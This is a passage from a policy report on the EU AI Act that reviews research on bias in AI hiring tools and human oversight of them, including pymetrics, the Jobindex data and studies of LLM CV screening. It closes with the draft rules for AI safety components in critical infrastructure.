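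The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of the rejected applications. Article 14(3) would let the provider prescribe this in its instructions, but nothing in the Act expressly requires it. If the recruiter reads 100 of the 900 rejected applications, she should find about 16 suitable people. She could then estimate that the scorer wrongly rejected roughly 80 to 200 people in total. She can invite the 16, but the chain would have to read more applications, lower the cut-off or have the scorer corrected to reach the others.

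A sample of this size provides little information about bias. If it contains 50 women and 50 men, the margin of error for the difference between their rates of wrong rejection is about 14 percentage points. With 500 of each, collected over many vacancies, the margin falls to between 4 and 5 points. A chain that hires constantly could collect a sample that large within a year, but a small firm probably could not.

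The recruiter should not know which applications the scorer rejected, or she may look for reasons to agree with it. The chain could hide the scores and mix the sample with shortlisted applications. It could also have her read the applications just below the cut-off, where she would probably find more suitable people per hour than in the random sample. But the random sample would still be needed to find people ranked near the bottom by mistake, such as an engineer whose foreign degree the scorer failed to recognise.

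Sampling also doesn't help people who never saw the advert. To find them, the chain would need to get figures from the advertising platform on who was shown the vacancy and compare them with the people qualified for the job.

Under the draft guidelines, an employer can use AI to check completed hiring decisions for patterns of bias without taking on a second high-risk system. Such a tool is exempt from the high-risk rules if it uses anonymised data and does not influence current applications.

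### An experiment in which people saw every candidate

Recruiters may not correct biased recommendations even when they can see every candidate. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States from an online research platform. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two white and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the participant). The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

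The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT, had other people rate them, and used the ratings to choose four of similar quality for each job. They indicated race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. All the candidates were men. The 16 jobs were either well paid, such as construction manager, or badly paid, such as housekeeper.

Each participant completed four scenarios, the first without advice and the others with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. In one, the advice was neutral and recommended one white and one non-white candidate. In another, it was moderately biased, favouring white candidates at rates based on how often three real language models had done so in a simulation, or favouring non-white candidates at the same rates. In the third, it was severely biased and recommended only white or only non-white candidates. Wilson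 and colleagues excluded scenarios in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, and others affected by an error in the recommendations, and analysed the remaining 1,526.

Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates must favour one group by two to one. The table gives the estimated share of decisions that favoured the white candidates.

| AI advice | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
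|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose fairly evenly. With biased advice they went where it pointed, whichever group it favoured. Under moderate bias, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's own rate of recommending white candidates, so on average they corrected nothing. Under severe bias they resisted a little. (Three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased advice and the two baselines fell short of statistical significance.)

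Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were still sometimes influenced by them. Their choices changed by an average of only 4% when severe bias matched the usual stereotype, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and other candidates for badly paid ones, but by 49% when equally severe bias ran the other way. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

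Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate how closely they associate two ideas, here race and social status. Those who took it first chose candidates who ran against the stereotype up to 13% more often. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between well-paid and badly paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes just before the task. Many employers use such tests in bias training, but a yearly course might not reproduce the effect.

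The experiment has other limits. The AI was simulated, no one got or lost a job, and most participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference in the exploratory analysis. More importantly, the qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the advice was a sensible way to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake. The discrimination exists only in the pattern across many choices, which a participant who saw four scenarios could hardly detect. A real recruiter has the same difficulty when several applicants are close, but has more chance to correct the tool when it recommends someone who is clearly worse.

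### A real recruitment platform

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, reached a more encouraging result with data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and typically contact 15 to 25 suitable people about each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates. They can consult or skip this list, and can run their own searches either way. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

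The researchers calculated the share of women in the database whom the recruiters contacted and divided it by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity. For the AI alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had contacted the top candidates on each list.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
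| Recruiters who consulted the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from later searches | 0.876 |

Women were under-represented in every row, but least so where recruiters used both the list and their own searches. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's indicates possible discrimination. Women's selection rate would have been below that threshold with the AI alone, but was above it in the recruiters' final selections.

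The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. Among recruiters who consulted the list, it was 0.734 for the candidates whose entries they saw in the results, 0.783 for those whose full CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to greater deliberation, which is plausible, but they did not measure how long recruiters thought about each candidate. Contacting a candidate also differs from glancing at an entry in more than the effort involved.

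Fairer selections did not seem to reduce quality in the available data. Candidates replied positively very slightly more often for vacancies with a higher ratio, but Jobindex does not know which candidates the companies eventually hired.

Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to consult the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so this was not a randomised experiment. The combined method may look better than unaided search partly because recruiters used it for different jobs. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the paper's text reports a significant difference of 0.063, but the ratios in its table differ by only 0.041. The comparison between the recruiters and the AI is firmer because it covers the same jobs. For the vacancies where recruiters consulted the list, the AI alone would have produced a ratio of 0.710, while the recruiters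 achieved 0.854.

A ratio below 1 does not by itself prove discrimination, because the researchers compared the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not. If Jobindex handled many vacancies for electricians, a trade in which 81% of the CVs come from men, even a fair recruiter would contact more men. Results by occupation reduce this problem and still show a gap, with women over-represented in only 13 of 87 job categories. In childcare, where women supplied 64% of the CVs, recruiters contacted them at 0.73 times the rate of men.

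### How both findings can hold

The American participants who received severely biased advice and the Danish recruiters who chose from the AI's list both made choices that fell between the AI's recommendations and what people chose without it. The Danish recruiters moved further from the AI. In the American case, the simulated AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs. Participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time with this advice and 49% of the time without it, so they closed about a fifth of the gap between always following the AI and choosing without advice. The Danish recruiters raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791, nearly 80% of the way to the 0.813 of recruiters who worked without the AI. This comparison is rough because the measures differ and the 0.813 comes from other vacancies.

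Several differences between the two settings could explain the result. The Danish recruiters were professionals choosing among people with different qualifications, so they had better reasons to depart from the list than participants choosing among four equal candidates. They could also run their own searches after consulting the list, which a supermarket recruiter who receives only a shortlist cannot do, and those searches produced the fairest selections in the study.

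The recruiters also did not know which candidates were women, because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from them. The researchers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. So the recruiters cannot have been deliberately correcting a bias against women, unless they guessed gender from career histories. More likely, they judged relevance differently from the AI, which may have learned from choices recruiters made when names and photographs were still visible. In the American experiment, by contrast, each candidate's race was easy to infer.

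If human review mostly moves outcomes towards what reviewers would have chosen on their own, it reduces discrimination only where reviewers are less biased than the tool. Participants in the American experiment chose fairly evenly on their own, but not all recruiters do.

### When the overseer has preferences too

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether recruiters correct biased recommendations. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. In the hiring half, the applicants were real people who had earlier added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The human resources professionals chose between two applicants at a time, for 12 pairs, and earned more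 if the person they chose had solved more sums. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.

A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest received grades from a "fair" AI, which the researchers built to exclude those two characteristics. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, adds that the researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

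The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one and afterwards rated it as equally fair. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They often overrode the AI, but no more often when it discriminated, so the high override rate was not evidence of effective oversight.

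Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. Before the choices began, 60% said they favoured German applicants and 51% said they favoured men. Yet those who decided alone slightly favoured women: a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. This difference disappeared with the fair AI. German professionals still chose fewer Italians when they used the fair AI, even though it ignored nationality. The link between stated preferences and choices was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

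The generic AI clearly reduced the share of Italians chosen. Its effect on women is less certain. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that it introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed results that it reduced an existing bias against men. Both could describe a shift towards men, and in the regression the AI's grades for gender had only a marginal influence.

The professionals would have earned more by copying the AI. Those in human resources chose people who had solved about 60 sums on average, no better than a random choice, whereas the generic AI's picks had solved 65 and the fair AI's 61. These figures probably overstate the AI's performance, since the researchers trained the models on the same group of applicants and kept no separate test set. The task also did not closely resemble a real job. A manager may know how to hire cashiers but not how to tell who is quick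 at sums, which could explain both the professionals' weak performance and their low regard for the AI's advice.

This may also be why these participants followed the AI so much less than the Americans. They saw a short table of characteristics with a grade for each, and could choose by whichever one they cared about. The Americans had four minutes to read whole CVs and could fall back on a simple recommendation. The effect of biased advice evidently depends on how the tool presents it, so a provider cannot assume that a result from one screen design applies to its own. People did not identify and disregard the biased advice in either experiment.

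The Joint Research Centre also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The report recommends reviewing overrides for bias and auditing the decisions that people make with the AI, because testing the AI alone would miss any bias its users add.

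### What recruiters think they control

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people who recruit in the United States about their use of generative AI, including chatbots and tools that summarise interviews. The participants said that they had the final word and that AI did only minor work or made no decisions. But they also described using it to define the qualifications for a job, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said.

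A recruiter who relies on an AI-written interview summary still decides whether to reject the candidate or invite them back. But if the summary omits the candidate's best answer, there is no recommendation or low score to prompt the recruiter to check. Meeting the applicant in person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears if AI wrote the criteria and the notes.

Many participants had not freely chosen to use these tools. Some were told to by management, and others felt they needed AI to stay productive or to cope with applicants who used it too. Participants reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters were losing skills, especially among junior recruiters, who may never learn to assess an applicant without help. Some recruiters no longer trusted polished applications and fell back on "vibe checks", which could reintroduce the prejudices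 that structured hiring is meant to prevent.

These accounts come from 19 people who had used generative AI in hiring, out of 560 the researchers contacted on LinkedIn. Three of the 19 withheld details because of company policy. The interviews cannot show how common such habits are or whether they changed who got hired.

The exemption for tools that draft job descriptions depends on a human recruiter having set the requirements. But a recruiter might ask a chatbot which qualifications a store manager needs, accept its list and paste it into the drafting tool. The tool would still appear to be doing only clerical work, because its input does not show that another AI system wrote the requirements.

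## Can better data make hiring tools fairer?

Recruiters cannot help applicants who are ranked too low for them to see, so fair hiring depends largely on how the scorer ranks people. Article 10 of the AI Act aims to make rankings fair through rules on data. But unfairness in hiring tools has four main sources, and complete and accurate data remove only one of them.

### Four sources of unfairness

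Better data can remove the unfairness that comes from missing groups. If the software company's 100,000 past applications include almost none from people with foreign degrees, the scorer has little to learn from and will probably judge such people badly. Article 10 requires the data to be sufficiently representative and the provider to identify gaps. Collecting more applications from this group should help.

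Biased labels are harder to deal with. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to the supermarket chain, and 300 of each were suitable. Its recruiters hired 150 of the suitable men but only 90 of the suitable women, and nobody else. A scorer that learns to reproduce these decisions perfectly will select women at 60% of the men's rate. The dataset covers every applicant, and every label correctly records whom the chain hired, so an inspector who rechecked the records would find no errors. With ten times as many applications, the scorer would only learn the same preference more precisely.

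The mistake is to take "hired" to mean "suitable". Article 10(2) covers this problem because it requires the provider to examine such assumptions and look for bias. But the provider first has to suspect that past recruiters were biased, and the chain never found out how the 210 suitable women it rejected would have performed.

*Proxies* are pieces of information that stand in for a protected trait. The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. It emerged in 2018 that the tool disadvantaged graduates of all-women's colleges, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) recount in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. A college's name on a CV is accurate, and education is relevant to many jobs, so requiring data to be accurate and relevant does not clearly exclude it. Deleting the name would leave other proxies, such as an applicant's choice of words,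 and some proxies cannot be separated from achievements that matter for the job.

The last source is a badly chosen target. If the scorer predicts who will still be in the job after a year, it may mark down people whom the chain's shift patterns drive out, such as parents of small children, even if they are excellent cashiers. This can happen even when the records of who left are accurate. Article 10(2) requires the provider to account for its design choices but does not expressly require evidence that the target corresponds to good work.

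The Act therefore addresses missing groups by setting a standard for the data themselves, but it mostly requires the provider to examine problems with labels, proxies and targets and take "appropriate" measures.

### One vendor and 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied how a deployed tool affected real applicants. The Stanford-led team obtained records from pymetrics, a hiring software vendor, on 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor could have confidential company information removed from the paper but could not veto its findings.

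Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games, which measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each customer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the customer's current employees in the role play from how random people in pymetrics' database play. It then recommends applicants whose play is similar enough to the employees', which was 58% of applicants on average. The researchers could not see the final decisions, but they assume that employers rejected most of the other applicants without reviewing them, because the average position drew 2,404 applications.

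This design can suffer from both the label problem and the target problem. The label marks people who work for the employer now, whether or not they work well, and the good examples cannot include anyone the employer has never hired. However, the games contain no names or colleges, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before use. Company-funded researchers had earlier confirmed this for the seven models they inspected.

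Bommasani and colleagues tested each position by the US four-fifths rule. In the version that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses, a tool has an *adverse impact* on a group if the group's rate falls below the 80% threshold and the gap is also too large to put down to chance. For groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants with selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, and a combined rate *p*, the test is whether

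*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

is at least 1.96. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.4 and *z* is about 4.4, so the gap counts. If it recommends 5 of 10 and 2 of 10, the ratio is the same but *z* is only 1.4, so it does not. Smaller gaps take more people to confirm. With selection rates of 50% and 40%, an employer needs about 190 applicants from each group.

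By this test, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants, compared with 0.5% on white applicants. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. (The team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives these figures as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.) Among applicants, 31% of Black people and 19% of Asian people applied to at least one position where the tool had an adverse impact on their group. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

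Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why the vendor's corrections fell short at these positions. A model that passed the vendor's tests may have failed later because the applicants differed from the people it was tested on. Article 10(4) aims to prevent that kind of mismatch by requiring data that fit the setting of use.

Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and the analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 did so, so the researchers think they have underestimated the problem. Their results may not apply to tools that read CVs. In the United States, adverse impact alone does not prove illegal discrimination, but it can lead to an investigation and serve as evidence in court. The researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, and could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

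### How pooling hides a gap

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported no group below the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined all positions: the tool recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. Their own finding differs because they looked at each position separately. Stanford HAI explains the difference with warehouse and finance jobs, and some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain:

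| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs. It favors Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavors them for finance jobs, so the pooled figures show perfect equality. In finance, the ratio of selection rates is 0.4, half the rule's threshold. The tool's high scores for Black warehouse applicants do not help Black applicants for finance jobs.

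Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their race. If 100 white people apply for each job, it recommends 100 of the 200. If 20 Black people apply for the warehouse job and 180 for the finance job, it recommends 52 of the 200. The pooled ratio is 0.52, although the tool recommends both groups at the same rate in each job.

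The AI Act does not specify at which level a provider must look for bias. A vendor with many customers has more data to test if it pools data from all of them, and pooling may also make its tool look less biased. Testing each position separately leaves fewer applicants per test and produces more false alarms, because hundreds of tests will turn up some large gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues found an adverse impact on Black applicants at 17.6% of positions before correcting for this and 10.6% after.

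Combining groups can hide a gap in the same way. When the researchers divided applicants by both race and sex, they found that 51% of Black women had applied to at least one position with an adverse impact on them. Part of the increase comes from the method, because the researchers now compared each group's rate with the highest of eight.

### Shared rejection through one vendor

Unlike one recruiter's prejudice, a vendor's mistake can affect the same applicant at several employers. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 12 of its games are the same for every position. Forty-two of its models were used for positions at more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would automatically be rejected at the others using it.

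Of the people who applied to four positions, 10%, or roughly 3,600 people, were rejected from all four. If each position had rejected 42% of its applicants independently of the rest, the share would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 under independence, but this group had only 522 people, so the 4% represents about 20 of them. These baselines are rough because rejection rates vary between positions. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rates and still found that, whatever the number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independence predicts. However, 84% of applicants applied only once.

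Some of this agreement may be justified, because several models may correctly reject the same person as unsuited to a kind of work. The researchers compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every company about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree about. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from ordinary agreement about who is qualified.

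A simulation gives better evidence. The team had pymetrics run 939 of its applicants through 495 models, and each applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job, even by the vendor's own standard. But people apply only to some jobs. Among the kinds of jobs that similar applicants sought, a person would have to apply to 25 to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

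Article 10 does little about shared rejection, because it applies to the data of one system at a time. It does not expressly require a vendor to count how often several of its customers reject the same person.

### Can language models pick the better candidate?

Many employers and vendors now screen CVs with general-purpose language models, often without adapting them. It makes sense to check whether such a model ranks applicants by their qualifications before asking whether it is fair. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, collected 186 real job adverts and had two language models, Claude and Gemini, write pairs of CVs that differed by one, two or three of the listed qualifications, so that one candidate was plainly better. A screening model could choose either candidate or abstain. The table shows how often it chose the better one,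 with a range where the result depended on which model had written the CVs.

| Screening model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
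| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most failures were abstentions, but Llama 3.1 8B chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its failures, compared with a median of 7% across all nine models. An abstention does little harm if a recruiter then reads both CVs, but many working systems have to produce a ranking. With real, anonymised CVs from an internet forum, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average.

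All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The larger and newer ones did better, so models released since have probably improved further. The more lasting lesson for vendors is that the choice of model matters a lot, since a cheap model can fail at a comparison that an expensive one gets right nine times in ten.

### Names, and no consistent loser

Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally good CVs that differed only in signs of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association. The right response was to abstain, but most models did so in fewer than 90% of pairs. When the researchers required a choice, the models tended to select white men least often, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups. The researchers suspect that developers over-corrected when they tried to train bias out of the models.

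Earlier models showed the opposite pattern. Wilson and Caliskan attached 80 names to 554 CVs and compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions using three *embedding models*, E5-Mistral-7b-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so a program can calculate how similar a CV is to a job description. Among the 10% of CVs most similar to a job description, white-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had the advantage over Black men's in every test.

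These percentages count tests and do not measure how large the advantage was. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured it with the same data in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. Among GritLM's top 50 candidates, the lower of the selection rates for white men and Black men was on average 76% of the higher one. The ratio fell below 0.8 in 55% of the screening scenarios, but only 21% fell below 0.666, a threshold they derived from statistical significance. They point out that no evidence shows 0.8 to be a better threshold than 0.7 or 0.9.

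Chance also matters with so few places. If a coin toss decided each of the 50, the ratio would fall below 0.8 nearly half the time. The 55% is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the fact that every test favoured white men over Black men. Wilson, Kang and colleagues reviewed 28 sets of fairness results on hiring tools, and 21 had no error range to show how much chance could have affected them.

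A name can also change an applicant's score without putting any group at a consistent disadvantage. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-9B write nearly a million CV summaries in which only the applicant's name varied. The factual sentences barely changed, but the closing sentence, which assessed the applicant's fit for the job, sometimes changed, especially with the three open models.

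The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score applicants out of ten. When the models read only the closing sentence, no group scored noticeably worse than the others on average. But the same CV's highest and lowest scores under eight different names were at least two points apart in 14% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 21% with Gemma. These figures were 5% and 8% when the models read the CV itself, and about as low when they read the full summary. No recruiters took part, so the experiment does not show how people would react to such sentences.

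An audit that compares group averages would miss this instability, because the gains and losses cancel out. But most of the summaries that were unusually sensitive to a change of name also varied when the researchers ran the model again with the same name. A vendor could therefore catch many of these cases, without knowing anyone's ethnicity, by producing each summary twice and sending the inconsistent ones to a person.

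### CVs that a chatbot wrote

Applicants now use language models too, and this creates a bias unrelated to race or sex. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 human-written CVs from before chatbots became common. They had seven language models produce new versions and then act as screeners. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.3-70B and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 (4-turbo, 4o and 4o-mini).

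Most of the models favoured their own version of a CV over the human-written one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore a CV's origin and by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

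People who write their own CVs are not a protected group under EU equality law, so a provider that checks only for prohibited discrimination could miss this bias. Article 10(4) offers a better argument for addressing it, because it requires test data that reflect how people behave where the system is used. A test set from 2019 would contain no chatbot-written CVs, so it could not reveal the bias.

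### The case for using a tool

Human hiring discriminates as well. Nghiem and colleagues cite a 2004 US field experiment in which applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In the later experiment with 83,000 applications, employers discriminated against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. That figure doesn't show that people are fairer than pymetrics, at 10.6%, because the economists compared equally strong applications, while the four-fifths rule compares everyone who applied, whatever their qualifications. Some of the employers probably also used software.

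About nine in ten positions in the pymetrics data showed no adverse impact on Black applicants under the corrected test. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research in which employers who followed an algorithm's recommendations found better or less conventional candidates, but in another result they cite, people with algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people without them.

A tool is also much easier to test and repair than a recruiter. No recruiter could assess the same 939 people for the jobs covered by 495 models, or reread a CV eight times with only the name changed. Xu and colleagues reduced one bias partly by rewording the model's instructions, whereas recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignored a warning that their AI might discriminate. But this helps a vendor only if it runs the right tests. pymetrics tested its models for bias, published research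 on them and opened its records to outsiders, but its pooled figures still did not show gaps at individual positions.

### What a provider would have to document

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (November 2026), describes what compliance could involve for a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model. Working with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Their hypothetical provider does not train the model further, so they apply Article 10 only to the provider's test data.

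The questions cover all four sources of unfairness. The provider should record which groups its test data might under-represent and whether each group's sample is large enough. It should also consider whether its definition of a "successful" past candidate repeats old bias, whether postcodes, schools or career gaps stand in for protected traits, and how it chose the target. Punzi and colleagues also ask whether accuracy differs between job categories, because pooled figures can hide such differences.

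As evidence, a provider could run an *ablation test*, removing one item, such as a college's name, from many CVs and recording how the scores change. Such a test would probably have exposed the problem with Amazon's tool. The provider should also record its prompts, settings and model version, because the model's developer may release an update that changes the scores.

A vendor that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model can measure what the model does with CVs, but it often cannot find out why. The Act requires developers of such models to prepare a detailed account of their training methods and design choices, but only the authorities receive it. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version. The Act also provides for voluntary template terms for contracts between developers and these companies, which the Commission's AI Office had not yet published.

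Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the list with users, and its questions have no pass marks. A vendor could answer all 488 questions honestly and still sell a scorer with a ratio of 0.4 for finance jobs, if it judged that it had taken appropriate measures.

### What Article 4a changes

Article 4a lets vendors and employers use ethnic data to find such gaps only where other data would not be enough. Name-swap tests use invented applicants, so a vendor whose scorer reads CVs may have to try them first. These tests show whether a model reacts to a name, so they do not work for games, which contain no names. They also cannot show whether biased labels or proxies disadvantage real minority applicants, which requires comparing real applicants' results by group.

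The supermarket chain may now do so for its own vacancies. If it needs about 190 applicants from each group to confirm a ratio near 0.8, it could probably test the scorer for cashiers but not for store managers. The software company could get enough applicants by combining applications for the same job from many chains. But the chains are probably not allowed to share their ethnic data, so the company would have to ask applicants directly, as pymetrics did where its customers allowed it.

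Independent researchers would face a similar obstacle. Bommasani and colleagues received individual records, including race, from the vendor. A European vendor that had collected such data under Article 4a would need other legal grounds to share them for a comparable study.

Employers also have a reason not to use the permission. If a chain checks its hiring tool and finds a ratio of 0.4, a rejected applicant could use that finding against it in court, so the chain's lawyers may advise against checking.

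## What do the rules demand in power, water and traffic systems?

Most AI in infrastructure helps run pumps, switches and signals, so its mistakes can cause physical harm, such as a burst water main, a collision or a winter blackout. Point 2 of Annex III covers such AI only if it is a safety component in one of the sectors listed there. Under the European Commission's draft interpretation, its user must also be an operator that the state has designated as critical.

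### What makes a part a safety component

The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A part now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers them. According to a recital, a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely to assist users, optimise performance or make a service more efficient or convenient. Providers write the intended purpose, so they have a good deal of control over the first half of the definition.

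They have less control over the half about failure, which depends on what happens when the system breaks. The European Commission gives the example of software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. The software is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. Software that learns when the household likes the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst it can cause is a cold room or a higher bill.

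The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about which AI systems qualify in infrastructure. A system would qualify only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity by detecting dangerous situations, detecting maintenance needs that would be dangerous to ignore, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, or supervising another safety system. Systems that only inform, support or optimise would not qualify.

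This reading seems to omit the part of the definition that covers failure. If a program adjusts the pressure in a gas network to save energy, and a fault in it could burst a pipe, it would meet the definition in Article 3. It probably wouldn't meet the draft's version, because nobody intends the program to protect anything. The Commission can cite recital 55 of the Act, which describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect it, but a court might well follow the article instead.

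### Which operators count

The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law that gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify the operators whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. The European Commission concludes that an AI system falls under point 2 only if one of these operators uses it.

Two water companies could therefore buy the same pressure monitor and face different rules. The monitor is high-risk if the state has designated the company, in this case one that supplies a large city, but not if the company is small and undesignated, even though pipes can burst in the same way at both. This distinction can be defended as proportionate, since far more people depend on the large company. It is harder to defend from the text of the Act, because the definition it borrows covers assets and networks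 necessary for an essential service, whoever owns them.

The condition also creates a problem for vendors, who may not know which of their customers are on the list. The Commission replies that an operator does not have to reveal its status, because it can require a compliant product in its tender, and that vendors can build every product to the high-risk standard. That should work for large buyers. The draft does not explain who must bring a system into compliance if the state designates its user after the purchase.

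The draft excludes nuclear-specific equipment, oil and hydrogen from point 2. AI in trains and aircraft can still be high-risk through the product safety route.

### What is in and what is out

The draft's examples show where the Commission would draw the line.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic; detecting heavy objects on weak bridges; translating between a control centre and drivers | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals; predicting maintenance |
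| Water | Sensing pressure in the network; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
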